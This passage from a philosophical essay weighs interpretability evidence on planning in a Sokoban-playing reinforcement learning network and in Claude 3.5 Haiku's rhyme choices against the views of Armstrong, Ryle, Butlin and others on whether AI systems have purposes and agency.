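For evidence of the second kind, researchers have to find a state inside the system and show that it affects behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves round a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learnt to play by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how the puzzle works or a procedure for planning.

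The researchers first looked for signs of a plan. For each square, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict from the network's activity whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another set of probes predicted the player's own path. Both sets did far better than similar probes given only the puzzle, so their predictions must have used computation the network had already done.

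When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several could grow at once. In some puzzles, the network first laid out an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the routes became more accurate and the network solved more puzzles of medium difficulty.

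They then tested whether the plans affected the player's moves, using puzzles with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the player as never taking the short route and as taking the first step of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases. In similar puzzles about pushing a box, the alteration worked in 80.6 per cent. Random alterations of about the same size worked in about 28 per cent of cases in the first set of puzzles and about 4 per cent in the second. A plan that merely accompanied the behaviour, as Malcolm feared intentions might, would not have had this effect. However, the researchers repeated the alteration to the short route at every move, so the results do not show that the network would have kept to the new plan by itself.

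### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Such a model produces text roughly a word at a time, so it might write a rhyming couplet without choosing the rhyme until it reaches the end of the second line. The researchers gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it produced a second line ending in "rabbit".

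The researchers divided the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur when the text involves a particular word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the preceding words to fit. When they suppressed both and added a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green". In another poem, where the model had written about a peaceful night, adding the same feature led it to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead.

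Researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" while a language model was writing 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. In a poem about a carrot, this worked only when they added the features at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, so either their method missed some plans or the model sometimes writes a line without planning its last word.

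Later work suggests that models differ in this respect. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares planning in several language models and describes inner mechanisms that resemble the one in Haiku. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, examines three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it to produce the rhyme.

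A doctor may be able to predict from a patient's rash that he will soon have a fever, although the rash doesn't cause the fever. Similarly, a probe can find information in a network even if that information plays no part in what the network does next. So a successful probe does not by itself show that the network has a purpose, or even a plan, in Armstrong's sense.

### Which of Armstrong's conditions the plans meet

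The experiments on the Sokoban network and on Haiku meet Armstrong's first condition, that an inner state causes the behaviour. They also give some evidence that the state guides the behaviour over time, since the planned rhyme affected the words in the middle of the line and altering the plan changed the player's whole route.

The evidence that information corrects the behaviour is stronger for the Sokoban network than for Haiku. Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appeared or vanished during play and the network changed its plan in response. With Haiku, the researchers changed the plan, and the line changed to match. They could test for correction by instead inserting a few words into the line that left no sensible way to end it with "rabbit". If the model then worked towards another rhyme, it would be doing something like what Armstrong's walker does when he finds a street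 closed.

A plan is also different from a purpose. Armstrong's walker wants a drink, and takes a side street because he believes it leads to the pub. Bush and colleagues changed the player's route, which is the equivalent of the side street. The player still pushed the boxes to the targets, but went a longer way round. Bush and colleagues would have come closer to finding the purpose if they had found a state that changed where the player tried to put the boxes, and had seen it work out new routes to get them there. Similarly, in the rhyme example, ending with "rabbit" is a means of completing the couplet, and the experiments do not identify the state, if there is one, that makes the model complete couplets.

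The results also do not show that either plan interacts with a variety of other goals, as a person's does. The Sokoban network has only one kind of task. It probably also fails the criterion in *Discovering Agents*, since a frozen network that had learnt to push boxes would be unlikely to adapt if the boxes began to slide towards the player instead. So a system may have an inner state that guides its behaviour but be unable to adapt when its actions have different effects.

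Ryle could accept all this and point out that the researchers identified the inner states from behaviour. They trained the Sokoban probes on what the player went on to do, and they counted an alteration as successful if the player then took the long route. He would be right that they could not have recognised a plan without knowing what acting on it looks like. But they then changed the behaviour by altering the state, which they could not have done if talk of a plan only summed up what the player was likely to do.

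*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. The researchers first tested what a language-model agent could do, then varied its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult and with goals that were steps towards other goals, but harder tasks and irrelevant things that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers then used probes to look for information about the goal inside the model, before and after it had reasoned about what to do. Both methods were needed because a failure in the behavioural tests could have come from either a weak grasp of the surroundings or not pursuing the goal, and probes alone would not have shown what the agent did with the information.

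### Philosophers for and against

In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, engineers give the system examples with the right answers, such as photographs with labels. Both kinds of system meet Dretske's conditions, because both learn to respond to different inputs in different ways. But labelling one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, whereas pushing a box in Sokoban changes the puzzle the player faces next. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour an action because of what it makes possible later. Butlin has also argued that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons. The Sokoban network seems to come close to this, although nobody built such a model into it.

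Butlin's distinction is harder to apply to language models, because companies usually train them first to predict human writing and then use reinforcement learning to improve their answers. Butlin has raised the worry that choosing words from a statistical model of human language looks nothing like pursuing a goal. That worry applies less to behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning, but it may be hard to tell which behaviour that is.

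*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a case that language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored text and the means to act, have goals. In a simulated town called Smallville, each character has a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the character observes, uses the language model to draw conclusions from these records, and makes plans. *AI Wellbeing* points out that people explain one another's behaviour in similar terms. This design also makes Armstrong's question unusually easy to investigate, because an experimenter can rewrite a character's goal in plain English and see whether its plans change.

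*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues more generally that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. It defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. It considers the objection that this is only a useful way of talking and that the systems are just mechanisms. Armstrong could reply that a system can be both an agent and a mechanism, as he thought people were. However, the conclusion depends mostly on the definitions, which even a thermostat seems to meet.

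Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program usually picks one partly at random. Keshet holds that this randomness is not choice, that the model's words get their meaning from people, and that its outputs are neither its own commitments nor guided by reasons. He is right about randomness, since adding a random element to a thermostat would not make it an agent. But something inside the model could still guide its words, and the experiments on rhymes are evidence that something does. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which requires more than purpose, since a dog that steals a sausage has a purpose but few people would hold it responsible as they would a person.

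*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such models as human, concludes that there is no strong evidence that they have intentionality, or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. It discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things because the model produces them by using a match between its inner states and the world. The overview replies that this would not show that the model uses the match intentionally. The reply is sound, since tree rings match a tree's age although the tree intends nothing. Wong (2025) complains that many writers assume that artificial systems can act and never ask how this is possible.

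Some of this disagreement may arise because "agent" covers several things. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes comparing systems on several dimensions, including how far they pursue goals, how independent they are, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons. The Sokoban network could then rank quite high for planning and low for independence. This describes such systems better than a yes or no, but anyone asking whether a missile acts will still have to say which dimensions matter for action.

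### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices by the person describing it. They say that agency requires four properties, and that whether a system has each one depends on these choices. One property is being an individual, and to ascribe it we must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Another is being the source of its own actions, which can depend on which variables we use to describe the causes.

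Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent if the analysis includes the people who designed it, but not if it leaves them out. The scores in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also depend on which outcomes the investigator chooses to consider. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural measures and attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges when many agents interact.

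That conclusion seems too strong if it means that all descriptions are equally good. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but once we choose a frame of reference, we can be wrong about his speed. Similarly, once we choose to consider the thermostat without its designers, it is a fact that it will not adapt to a heater that cools. Some frames also leave out things we want to explain. If we described the Sokoban network only by its moves, we could not explain why changing a particular pattern of activity sends the player the long way round.

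*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* is right that facts about a system may not settle where its boundary lies. If the character in Smallville includes the text that states its goals, then it contains a state that helps produce its plans, much as Armstrong required. If the character is only the language model that reads the text, its goal comes from outside, like the temperature a householder sets on a thermostat.
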